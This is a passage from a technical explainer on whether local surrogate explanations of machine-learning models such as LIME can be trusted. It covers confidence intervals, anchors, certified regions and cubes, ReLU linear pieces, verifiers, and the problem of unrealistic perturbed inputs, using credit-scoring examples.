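Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME, which computes such intervals. It assumes that the target model's output for an altered input z is

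$$y = \phi^{\top} z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_{x_0}(z)}\right),$$

where φ contains the coefficients and ϵ is random noise. But a target model usually has no noise, because it gives the same output every time for the same input. What the formula treats as noise is the systematic gap between a curved model and a straight line. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, the uncertainty about φ shrinks to zero, while the error term converges to the bias of the linear model.

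In the earlier example, f(u) = u³, the best-fitting line has a slope of 3 if the samples have equal weights and a standard deviation of 1 around u = 0. This approach gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2.5 to 3.5 with 100 samples, and 2.93 to 3.07 with 5,000. Neither interval contains the model's true slope at u = 0, which is 0. Raising u from 0 to 0.5 would increase the output by 0.125, but a reader of the second interval would expect an increase of about 1.5.

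The interval even understates the sampling noise in this example. Slopes from repeated runs would vary about 2.6 times as much as it implies, because the line fits worst at distant samples, which also influence the slope most.

The intervals computed from a small sample were usually consistent with the results from a much larger one. BayesLIME's 95 per cent intervals from 100 samples contained the coefficient from 10,000 samples in 91 to 97 per cent of cases across two tabular datasets and eleven classes of images. Slack and colleagues call the latter the "true" coefficient, by which they mean the coefficient of the best-fitting line. They also acknowledge that their method may fail to capture a highly nonlinear model.

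The intervals help show whether an explanation depends on which samples happened to be drawn. Zhao and colleagues ran LIME three times on a picture of a dog, with 100 samples per run, and got noticeably different explanations. Wide, overlapping intervals would be a reason not to trust the ranking of features in any of them. BayesLIME can also estimate how many more samples are needed for a given precision. In BayLIME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, prior knowledge about the coefficients also narrows the intervals, so repeated runs agree more closely even if that knowledge is wrong.

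*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that explanations may look deceptively precise, and lists the finite number of samples as only one of several sources of uncertainty. BayesLIME does estimate the gap between line and model as well, but as an average over the weighted samples. For a particular input z, it gives the variance of its prediction as

$$\bigl(z^{\top} V z + 1\bigr)\, s^2 \cdot \frac{N}{N-2},$$

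where N is the number of samples, s² is the average squared error of the fit, and V describes the uncertainty about the coefficients. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) notes that earlier work used this variance as a proxy for local uncertainty about the model. With many samples, V shrinks to zero and the variance approaches s² for every input. An income just past a jump in the bank's model then gets the same margin of error as one where the line and the model agree exactly.

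## Can an explanation come with a region in which it is guaranteed?

Some methods attach a region to an explanation, so a reader can check whether a changed input falls inside it before relying on the explanation for that input. The simpler methods guarantee only that the model's decision stays the same throughout the region. Others guarantee that a surrogate's output stays close to the target model's within the region, which is necessary for what-if statements about a score.

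### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule that fixes some features and leaves the others free to change. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the method to make clear which inputs an explanation covers. For a model that predicts whether loans will go bad, one of the paper's anchors is that if the applicant's FICO score (a US credit score) is at most 649, the model predicts a bad loan. If an applicant with a score of 600 wonders whether a smaller loan would change the prediction, she can see that the rule would still apply to her.

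A rule A that the explained input satisfies is an anchor if

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl[f(z) = f(x_0)\bigr] \ge \tau.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)$ is the distribution of altered inputs that satisfy the rule. The left-hand side is the rule's *precision*, and Ribeiro and his co-authors require it to be at least 0.95. The rule's *coverage* is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it.

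The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. It uses a bandit algorithm to find the best next condition with few runs of the model. The algorithm spends most of those runs on the most promising candidates. The software keeps ten candidate rules at each step. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that very probably reach the required precision.

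Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who applies explanations to unseen cases from three tabular datasets. Predictions from anchors were right 93 to 99.7 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and model, but an average anchor covered only 1 to 29 per cent of the cases. Predictions from LIME's linear models, applied to every case, were right 66 to 81 per cent of the time. The researchers also let the user skip cases where LIME's linear model was unsure, and tuned the cut-off on the test data until the precision matched that of anchors. Neither method then had consistently better coverage. A cut-off based on distance from the explained case did strictly worse.

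Higher precision tends to mean lower coverage. Dasgupta and colleagues explained one person's income prediction with two anchors, one with a required precision of 0.5 and one with 0.95. The stricter anchor raised the share of covered test cases with the same prediction as that person from 95 to 98 per cent, but it covered only 1,690 cases instead of 7,438. They stress that such percentages depend on the population. A rule that is right for 95 per cent of one bank's customers may do worse at another bank.

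Anchors are limited for answering what-if questions. They cover the decision and not the score, so they cannot be used to confirm that £2,000 more income adds 0.2 points. They also give no information about inputs outside the rule, which are the ones that matter to someone who wants a different decision. Near the decision boundary, an anchor may leave few features free to change. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor fixed nine of his twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases, although readers may still apply it too widely.

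### The ball around a nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation can also imply a region. If x′ is the closest input that gets a different decision, then every input closer to x0 than x′ gets the same decision as x0. Dasgupta and colleagues describe this region as an open ball around x0 with radius equal to the distance to x′, and suggest checking it the same way as an anchor.

In the credit example, where the bank approves applications that score at least 0.54, the nearest approved application has a credit limit about £1,210 higher and a history about 0.8 years longer. If £1,000 and one year count equally, it is 1.45 away from the applicant, so the bank would refuse any application closer than that. This corrects the surrogate in one small range. At a limit £1,420 higher, the surrogate gives a score of 0.542 and predicts approval, but the application is only 1.42 away, so the bank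 would refuse it.

If the search has missed a nearer input with a different decision, the ball is too large.

### Boxes with an unchanged prediction

In *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) look for the largest box around the explained input in which the prediction stays within a chosen range. A box gives an interval for each numeric feature and a list of values for each categorical one. Its edges can fall anywhere, whereas anchors usually either fix a feature or free it entirely, unless the analyst bins its values beforehand.

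Their main example is a 22-year-old woman who asks for a loan of €4,000 to buy a car. The model puts her in the moderate risk class, and the bank rejects her application. The table shows the changes that would leave her in that class.

| Feature | Her value | Range if all features can change together | Range if only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19–22 | 19–75 |
| Loan amount (€) | 4,000 | 4,000–5,389 | 2,127–8,424 |
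| Duration (months) | 30 | 26–33 | 6–44 |
| Housing | rents | rents | rents, owns or lives rent-free |

If only her age changed, the model would still put her in the moderate class at 75, but the box only allows ages up to 22. Presumably a higher age would change the class when combined with some of the other values in the box. The last column therefore applies when a single feature changes, and the box when several change together.

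The aim is a box in which every input gets the same prediction. The software cannot check every input, so it fits the box to a finite set of samples. Dandl and colleagues therefore added a step that draws new samples, cuts away parts of the box with other predictions and extends the box where it can. In tests on six datasets, this step improved the boxes from every search method they tried, but it required about 57,000 additional runs of the model on average.

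They also suggested using such boxes for LIME. The software would check the gap |f(x) − g(x)| instead of the model's prediction, and search for the largest box in which the gap is at most ε.

### A box in which the surrogate is faithful

Havasi and colleagues developed a method that finds such a box and adds a statistical guarantee. They define a box's *purity* as the share of its volume in which the surrogate is within the tolerance. The method aims to find the largest box by volume that contains the explained input and has a purity of at least 99 per cent. Rescaling a feature does not change which of two boxes is larger, so features measured in pounds and years need no common unit.

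Sampling the whole input space at once fails when there are many features. Large areas contain no samples, so the software includes them in the box by mistake, and the purity is close to zero. The method therefore builds the box up from single features.

1. For one feature at a time, with the others fixed, it draws random values between the lowest and highest in the data and records where the surrogate is faithful. In the experiments it continued until it had 100 faithful samples.
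2. It searches for the interval around the explained input that contains the most faithful samples and no unfaithful ones, then extends the sides until they meet an unfaithful sample or the limit of the data.
3. It tests the result on new random inputs. If any of them is unfaithful, it adds them to the record and repeats step 2.
4. It merges the features into larger and larger groups, one additional feature at a time, and repeats the search and the test for each group. It only searches within the intervals it has already found.

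The test in step 3 is simple. If the purity of a box is below ρ, the probability that M random inputs are all faithful is less than $\rho^M$. To keep the risk of accepting such a box below δ, the test needs

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln \rho} \right\rceil$$

faithful inputs in a row. For a purity of 99 per cent and a confidence of 99 per cent, this is 459. Because the software tests many boxes, a bad one could pass by luck, so Havasi and colleagues make each test stricter than the one before. By their formula, the first test takes 507 faithful inputs and the hundredth 1,343. A single unfaithful sample is enough to reject a box, so the boxes that pass are usually much purer than required, at around 99.99 per cent.

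The method does not always find the largest box. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that reliably comes close to the largest box needs a number of runs on the order of

$$\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor},$$

where D is the number of features. This is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. In the proof, the surrogate remains faithful when half of the features change a lot together, but only for one particular choice of that half. Each run of the model can test only one choice, so the algorithm has to try a large part of them. With 10 features, 252 runs are no obstacle, since the method uses tens of thousands anyway. With 30, it used about 245,000 runs on a cancer dataset, so it could easily miss a much larger box if the model resembled the one in the proof.

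Havasi and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones on artificial data with five clusters. The first simpler method grows a ball around the explained input until the test fails, and the second grows a box side by side in small steps. The table shows the average share of the explained input's cluster that falls inside each region when the surrogates are linear.

| Region | Random forest, 2 features | Random forest, 10 features | Neural network, 10 features |
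|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 8.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Box grown in steps | 66.5% | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| Box built up from single features | 82.0% | 53.1% | 31.7% |

The ball does so badly because it has to stop growing as soon as the surrogate fails in any direction, whereas the box can be narrow in that direction and wide in the others. With 10 features and the random forest, the new method needed about 54,000 runs per explanation, roughly ten times as many as LIME's default.

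These boxes mostly support claims about the model's decision rather than its score. In this comparison, Havasi and colleagues counted the surrogate as faithful if it predicted the same class as the model or if the two confidences differed by less than 10 per cent. A surrogate that gives 0.55 where the model gives 0.95 therefore counts as faithful. Boxes for claims about the score would probably be smaller.

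Another experiment tested whether the boxes can expose a misleading explanation. For each of five real datasets, the researchers took an important feature and a linear surrogate that gave it a weight of zero. They computed boxes for this surrogate against two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five datasets, the boxes were much smaller along that feature for the model that used it. The researchers chose inputs near the decision boundary where the surrogate clearly failed for this model, so the test does not show how often the method would detect subtler errors. In one case the box was also small for the model that ignored the feature, because the search had missed a larger box. A narrow box is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a feature, while a wide one comes with the statistical guarantee.

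### A cube with a minimum fidelity

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use a cube instead of a box. Every feature may change by up to the same amount w, the cube's half-width, in either direction. They define fidelity at an input as 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| and look for the largest cube in which fidelity never falls below a threshold θ. In their main experiments θ is 0.75, so the surrogate may differ from the model by up to 0.25.

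The software tests a series of cubes, ten in the experiments. If a cube passes, the next one is twice as wide, or halfway to the smallest cube that has failed. If a cube fails, the next one is halfway between it and the largest cube that has passed. Each test samples only the part of the cube outside the last one that passed. Dhurandhar and his co-authors propose three ways to choose the samples.

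- The uniform strategy draws all of them at random.
- The uniform incremental strategy draws random centres and samples around each. It repeats this with twice as many centres and half as many samples around each.
- The adaptive incremental strategy also starts from random centres, but keeps only the half with the lowest fidelity nearby and samples more around those. It continues until it finds a violation or has one centre left.

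The cube fails if any sample falls below the threshold. In the experiments, the uniform strategy was enough for up to about 100 features, the incremental one worked best at around 1,000, and the adaptive one worked best at 10,000 or more.

A cube can pass the test although the fidelity is too low somewhere inside it. Let m be the true minimum fidelity in the cube and $\hat m$ the lowest value among the samples. For the uniform strategy with Q samples per test, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that

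$$\Pr\bigl[\hat m - m \le \eta\bigr] \ge 1 - \min_i \exp\bigl(-Q\,F_i(m + \eta)\bigr),$$

where η is a margin of error and $F_i(m + \eta)$ is the share of inputs in the i-th tested part with a fidelity of at most m + η. The logic is that if a share q of the inputs is almost as bad as the worst one, Q random samples miss all of them with a probability of at most $e^{-Qq}$. With 1,000 samples and a share of 1 per cent, this is less than 1 in 20,000. With a share of 1 in 10,000, it is about 90 per cent. Nobody knows the shares in advance, so the software estimates them from the same samples. The bounds for the other two strategies have the same form, but they use the shares around the sampled centres.

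Their artificial test case shows how small the bad areas can be. Near the explained input, the model outputs the sum of the d features, but the explanation gives each feature a slope of 0.75 instead of 1. The gap is a quarter of the absolute value of the sum, so the explanation is within 0.25 of the model as long as the sum is between −1 and 1. If all the features change by w in the same direction, the sum is dw, so the correct half-width is 1/d.

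With ten features, the correct half-width is 0.1. In a cube with a half-width of 0.15, the surrogate is off by as much as 0.375 at two opposite corners. But it is off by more than 0.25 at only about 1 in 11,000 of the inputs in that cube, so 1,000 random samples would miss all of them about 91 per cent of the time. In the experiments, the estimated half-widths were between 0.1 and 0.117 with 10,000 samples per test.

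If the analyst knows how fast the model's output can change, part of the region needs no sampling at all. Suppose that the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, that the surrogate has the coefficients w₁ to w_d, and that the two agree at x0. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so they are still within ε of each other if

$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert (w_1, \dots, w_d) \rVert + L}.$$

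In the credit example, the tolerance is 0.05 and, near the applicant, L is at most 0.12, so the radius is 0.05/(0.10 + 0.12) = 0.23. This is much smaller than the 1.16 from the curvature bound, which accounts for the surrogate and the model starting out in the same direction. The search can start from this radius.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also compared LIME and SHAP explanations by the size of their cubes. LIME's were typically much larger. SHAP usually had a fidelity of 1 at the explained input, but its fidelity fell quickly nearby. LIME's fidelity was often lower at the input but stayed above the threshold farther from it. For one home loan applicant, LIME's fidelity at the explained input was 0.87. For another, it was below 0.75, so LIME had no cube, although SHAP had one. Width alone is a poor basis for choosing an explanation. If a model's output varies little, a surrogate whose coefficients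 are all zero could have a very wide cube but give the applicant no information.

### What a region means for a change to one feature

In the artificial test case, a single feature can change by 1 before the surrogate is off by more than 0.25, however many features there are. The cube allows each feature to change by only 0.1 when there are ten features, and by 0.001 when there are a thousand. Someone who uses the cube but wants to change only one feature would therefore reject most of the changes for which the explanation is good enough. The cube's limit is needed only when many features may change at once.

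The box with the largest volume can be just as unhelpful. In the credit example, suppose the credit history can be up to five years longer or shorter. The largest box in which the surrogate is always within 0.05 covers all of those years but lets the credit limit change by only about £200, compared with £1,580 if the history stays the same. A smaller box that lets both change by 0.84 would be more useful to someone who asks about the limit.

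A region's purity can also overstate how reliable the surrogate is for a single change. When only income varies, the changed inputs lie on a line through the box. If the box has two or more features, that line has no volume, so the purity could be 100 per cent even if the surrogate were wrong along the whole line. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In a box with ten features, a smaller box in the middle that is 63 per cent as wide in every direction has only 1 per cent of the volume. The surrogate could be wrong everywhere in the smaller box, which contains all the modest changes, and the larger box would still have a purity of 99 per cent.

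Havasi and colleagues' method partly prevents this, because it tests each feature alone first. If the surrogate were wrong for most incomes near the applicant's, the first test would very probably fail. But the test covers the interval that the software finds at that stage, and the final box may be much narrower. For example, the interval for income alone might run from £10,000 to £60,000, and one per cent of that is £500. If the final box only covers £29,000 to £32,000, that £500 could be a sixth of it.

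Computing a separate guarantee for the specific change is better. To cover incomes from £30,000 to £32,000 with everything else unchanged, an analyst can run the model on 459 random incomes in that range. If the surrogate is faithful for all of them, the analyst can be 99 per cent confident that it is faithful for at least £1,980 of that £2,000 range. One-feature regions are also much easier to find. In the one-feature artificial test case, all three of Dhurandhar and colleagues' strategies found the correct half-width with only ten samples per test.

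An analyst who has run the model 459 times could give the applicant the results directly. The region is useful when the explanation will later reach people who cannot run the model, because it lets them see which questions they can answer with the coefficients. For these readers, an explanation could list both a joint box and one range per feature, as in Dandl and colleagues' table.

### Exact linear pieces of a neural network

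For some neural networks, an analyst with access to their internal calculations can compute a region without sampling. A linear surrogate can be exactly right on each flat piece of a network with rectified linear units (ReLUs). *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this to convert a network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows how to compute the piece around a given input.

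A ReLU receives a number z and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the explained input, some of the units are on and the others are off. As long as no unit switches, each one either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear. The input to unit j is then

$$z_j(x) = z_j(x_0) + \nabla z_j(x_0)^{\top}(x - x_0),$$

and the condition that it keeps its sign is a linear inequality. Together, the inequalities for all units describe a region with flat sides, called a polyhedron. The distance from x0 to the nearest side is

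$$r = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x_0)|}{\lVert \nabla z_j(x_0) \rVert}.$$

Take an invented network with two hidden units, where u is additional income in thousands of pounds and v is additional years in the current job:

$$f(u,v) = 5 + 0.1\max(0,\,6+u) + 0.2\max(0,\,u+2v-4).$$

At (0, 0), the score is 5.6, the first unit is on and the second is off. The network equals 5.6 + 0.1u as long as u is at least −6 and u + 2v is at most 4. The distances from (0, 0) to the boundaries of this region are 6 and 4/√5 ≈ 1.79, so the formula holds for any change with a length of up to about 1.79. If only income changes, the formula is exact for increases of up to £4,000. With £3,000 more and an extra year in the job, the second unit switches on and the formula is wrong.

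A particular change is even easier to check. The analyst runs the network on the changed input and checks whether every unit is still in its original state. If so, the network is linear all the way from the explained input to the changed one, because the polyhedron contains the straight line between any two of its points. The same run therefore covers every smaller change in the same direction.

In practice the pieces tend to be tiny. Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. The median distance from a test image to the edge of its piece was 0.0006, and no two of the 10,000 test images were in the same piece. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* also concludes that the pieces of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees.

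*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proposes a training method that enlarges a ReLU network's linear regions. The expected distance from an input to the nearest boundary between regions shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the network's number of units, according to *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023).

Lee and colleagues also trained their network to have larger pieces. This raised the median distance to 0.0092 at the same accuracy of 98 per cent, and to 0.0297 when they accepted 97 per cent. A bank could do the same to make its explanations hold for larger changes, but an analyst who has to explain an existing model cannot change it.

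The output of such a network has no jumps, so even when a piece is small, its formula stays approximately right for some distance after a unit switches. In the invented network, it is off by only 0.04 at £4,200 more income, and it stays within 0.05 up to £4,250. With many units, hundreds of small bends might add up to very little, or partly cancel. The exact piece is therefore a safe minimum for the faithful region, which can be much larger.

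When only one feature changes, an analyst can follow the line past the first piece into the next ones. Within each piece, the gap between the network and a linear surrogate changes at a constant rate, so the gap is largest either where a unit switches or at an end of the line. Checking those points is enough to guarantee a limit on the gap across the whole range, including every income between them.

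### Guarantees from network verifiers

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly certifies that a network's decision stays the same. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the decision for any change to the other features within a stated distance. This resembles an anchor with 100 per cent precision. A verifier, a program that proves properties of a network for all inputs in a given set, checks the guarantee.

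Such proofs can take a very long time because the problem is NP-hard in general and no known method solves every case quickly. However, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), finding an optimal set of features, from which none can be removed, is feasible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, available methods find valid sets that may contain unnecessary features. *FAME* (2026) allows such features so that it can run faster. It computes limits on the network's output that are wider than necessary but certain to be correct, so every set that passes its check is valid.

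Other researchers offer guarantees that hold only with a certain probability. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify the stability of attributions for any model, because strict guarantees were often too cautious to be useful. Stability is different from fidelity, so their certificate does not show that a surrogate's numbers are right. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that a model's predictions can remain reliable under conditions where its explanations do not. It proposes certifying the conditions under which an explanation is both faithful and stable, and says that certification of explanations "barely exists" compared with that of predictions.

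Verifiers could also check what-if statements about scores. If the target model is a ReLU network and the surrogate is linear, the difference f − g is also a ReLU network. If a verifier can prove that this difference stays between −ε and ε for every input in a box, the guarantee would cover the whole box, whereas Havasi and colleagues' method covers 99 per cent of the volume. The bank would have to run the verifier itself or give someone else access to the network's weights.

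## What if the changed input is unrealistic, or other variables would change too?

A surrogate can be faithful in a region that includes inputs that would never occur, because the tests only compare the surrogate with the target model. A realistic input can also be the wrong one to examine if it leaves out other changes that would happen at the same time. For example, if the applicant took a better-paid job, her savings and debts would probably change along with her income.

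| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| What would the model output if her income were £2,000 higher and everything else the same? | Run the model, or use a surrogate that is faithful there |
| Could an application with those values occur? | Compare it with real applications and known limits |
| What would happen to her score if she took a job that pays £2,000 more? | Work out what else the job would change, then run the model on the result |

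A surrogate can only help estimate the model's output for a given set of values. It contains no information about whether those values could realistically occur together or how changing one would affect the others.

### Changing one of two linked features

A widely used breast cancer dataset records the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei in tumour samples, which are almost perfectly correlated. A circle with a perimeter of 88 has a radius of 14, and no other outline with that perimeter can have a larger average radius. If an analyst enters a radius of 16 and a perimeter of 88, the model will still return a number, even though no such nucleus can exist. Income and debt are less tightly linked. If people with high incomes usually have large mortgages, a high income with no debt is unusual but possible.

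In a box for radius and perimeter, the real nuclei lie in a thin strip. If that strip takes up less than 1 per cent of the box's volume, a purity of 99 per cent guarantees nothing about the real nuclei.

A model has to extrapolate for inputs far from its training data, which can make it respond to irrelevant features. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained a random forest on 200 simulated cases in which the outcome depended only on x₁. A second feature, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were data, but they also changed with x₂ in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low.

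The reason is that a decision tree divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. If a rectangle extends into a corner with no training cases, predictions there use the average of cases elsewhere in the rectangle. If both features of a case are high and only x₂ drops, the case can land in a rectangle whose training cases all have a low x₁, so the prediction falls.

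Hooker and Mentch therefore advise against using ICE curves, which change one feature at a time, for flexible models when features are dependent. In their simulations, the curves of neural networks differed considerably from the true relationship when two features were correlated. Linear regression did not have this problem. An ICE curve still describes the model itself correctly. The forest's output does fall when x₂ drops, but this results from how trees extrapolate to regions without data, not from similar cases in the training data.

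*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of SHAP and other methods that mix values from different rows of a dataset. Mixed rows can describe retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born. The paper's alternatives keep the new rows close to the data, but they measure a feature's importance across a whole dataset, not the effect of a change for one person.

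The model's probabilities may also be poorly calibrated on altered inputs. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 belong to the class. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports that common neural networks for tables and images are badly calibrated on the altered inputs that explanation methods use. If altering an input lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the model's output has changed, but the class may not be any less likely.

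### How often sampled inputs are unrealistic

Burger measured this in his second experiment, which has two parts. The first covers unusual combinations. He added random noise to real cases from the breast cancer data, either independently for each feature or with the same correlations as the data. He counted an altered case as unusual if it was farther from its nearest real cases than 90 per cent of a separate set of real cases were from theirs.

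| Pair of features | Correlation | Unusual with independent noise | Unusual with correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius and perimeter | 0.998 | 66.4% | 11.7% |
| Radius and texture | 0.31 | 7.5% | 7.3% |

Independent noise is therefore a problem mainly for strongly linked features, and more noise makes it worse. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.95, quadrupling the independent noise raised the share of unusual inputs from 11 per cent to 67 per cent.

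Burger also tested how often altered records contain impossible values. He used five numeric features from the census dataset: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, he generated 5,000 altered records and checked them for impossible negative values and working weeks over 168 hours. With independent noise, 72.9 per cent of the records had at least one of these errors, and with correlated noise, 73.2 per cent did. There were no errors when he instead drew whole records from the 150 most similar people in the data.

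Almost all the violations came from capital gains and losses, which are zero for most people. Normally distributed noise around zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two values is negative about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5²). Preserving correlations does not stop values from falling below zero.

The 73 per cent does not apply to LIME in general. When Burger tested LIME's own sampling on six census features that did not include capital gains or losses, only 0.2 per cent of the samples broke a physical limit. But his test for unusual combinations flagged 36 per cent of the samples, compared with 10 per cent of real people.

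### Surrogates that agree on real people

Burger's third experiment tested whether the realism of the samples affects the explanation. The target model was a random forest that used age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, he drew 1,500 records from the 150 most similar people in the training data and fitted a surrogate with LIME's procedure, without bins. He then shuffled some or all of the columns, which keeps each feature's values but breaks up the combinations, and fitted the surrogate again. As a control, he drew a new set of unshuffled records.

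He tested every surrogate on the 50 most similar people in a separate set of real records. The table shows how often the feature with the largest coefficient differed from the one in the original explanation.

| Samples | Top feature differed | Mean squared error on real people |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | – | 0.0064 |
| Records drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numeric columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
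| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampling | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling changed the top feature in 16 to 20 per cent of cases but hardly affected the error on real people. Some of these changes are sampling variation, because a new draw of unshuffled records also changed the top feature in 8 per cent of cases. The result for LIME's own sampling is harder to interpret because its samples are both less realistic and drawn from the whole population instead of from similar people. Burger does not attribute the difference to either cause.

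Two surrogates that make very different what-if predictions may perform equally well in a test on real cases. Suppose, among people like the applicant, every additional £1,000 of income comes with £500 more debt. The three invented surrogates below make the same predictions for all of these people, but different predictions for what would happen if only income changed.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
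|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient per £1,000 of income | +0.10 | +0.025 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient per £1,000 of debt | −0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Income up £2,000, debt up £1,000 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Income up £2,000, debt unchanged | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

The surrogates agree whenever the income coefficient plus half the debt coefficient is 0.025. Real data would never follow such a pattern exactly, but small deviations do little to distinguish the surrogates. If someone's debt is £100 off the pattern, A and B differ by only 0.015, well within a tolerance of 0.05. To find out which surrogate is right about a rise in income alone, the analyst has to run the model on an application that breaks the pattern.

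### Explanations fitted only to real data

One way to avoid unrealistic samples is to use only real cases. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) presents SLISE, a method that fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs for existing cases. SLISE requires the surrogate to match the model exactly at the explained input, and looks for the surrogate that matches it on as many real cases as possible.

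Let r_i be the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's for case i, and let n be the number of cases. Apart from penalties that keep the coefficients small, SLISE minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\varepsilon^2 - r_i^2)\left(\frac{r_i^2}{n} - \varepsilon^2\right),$$

where H is 1 if the gap is within the tolerance ε and 0 otherwise. Each case within the tolerance lowers the sum by almost ε², and a case outside it has no effect, however badly the surrogate fits. Dividing r_i² by n makes the size of the gaps a secondary concern, so without the penalties a line that matches more cases always does at least as well as one that matches fewer cases more closely. Finding the best line is NP-hard. The software therefore starts with a smooth version of the yes-or-no cut-off, finds the best line for that, and makes the cut-off sharper in stages.

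SLISE also returns the list of cases that the line matches, which partly describes the faithful region. The list may include cases very different from the explained one, because SLISE compares only outputs and has no measure of distance.

Björklund and colleagues apply SLISE to particle physics, where a neural network classifies sprays of particles as coming from a quark or a gluon. Artificial sprays could violate the conservation of energy, and the network was trained only on sprays that obey it. Across their datasets, SLISE's surrogates were within 0.1 of the model for a larger share of other real cases than LIME's or SHAP's were, partly because SLISE is designed to maximise the number of cases it matches.

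The drawback is that the data contain no evidence about changes that never occur in them. If income and debt always move together, surrogates A, B and C fit the data equally well, so SLISE's choice depends on its penalty on large coefficients, which would favour B of the three. If the bank's model actually behaves like A, the applicant would read that £2,000 more income adds 0.05 points when it adds 0.20. Björklund and colleagues write that SLISE's coefficients describe how changing the input would affect the prediction. This interpretation is safe only for changes that resemble differences between real cases, and they acknowledge that importance can shift between strongly correlated features.

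### The case for unrealistic inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that changing one input alone is legitimate when the question is how the model works. They distinguish a person's real features from the values entered into the model. An analyst can enter an income of £32,000 for an applicant who earns £30,000, and the output still shows how the model responds to that entry. The analyst doesn't need to know how income and debt affect each other in reality, because only the entered values determine the output.

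Their example is a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, in a population where the two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. The input (1, 0) therefore never occurs. A Shapley value that averages only over realistic inputs gives x₂ a contribution of 0.25 when both features are 1, because knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁. If unrealistic inputs are allowed, x₂ gets zero. This is correct for this model, but you couldn't tell from realistic inputs alone that it ignores x₂.

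In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether to change features independently or respect their correlations depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and used two versions of Shapley values to choose which of each applicant's features to set to the average. The version that changes features independently lowered the predicted risk much more than the one that respects correlations. But the version that respects correlations was better for a scientific question, finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response.

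The loan result is limited because the model was a logistic regression. Its log odds are linear in the features, so it behaves the same way on unrealistic inputs as on realistic ones, which a random forest might not do. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland object to changing features independently in risk management for a similar reason. The model then has to score inputs that never occur, which can make the attributions of highly correlated features implausibly large.

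A what-if statement can still be true of an input that no applicant will ever have. Testers need such inputs to check whether the bank's model handles odd applications sensibly. Burger advises stating when an explanation is about hypothetical inputs, so that nobody mistakes it for a description of plausible cases.

### Acting on one variable changes others

Someone who wants a better decision has to act in the world, where a change to one variable usually affects others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank's model grants a loan if

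$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{balance} \ge \$225{,}000.$$

The person's total is $200,000, so the bank refuses. With the balance unchanged, the salary would have to rise by $25,000. But if people in this position save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the total reaches 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

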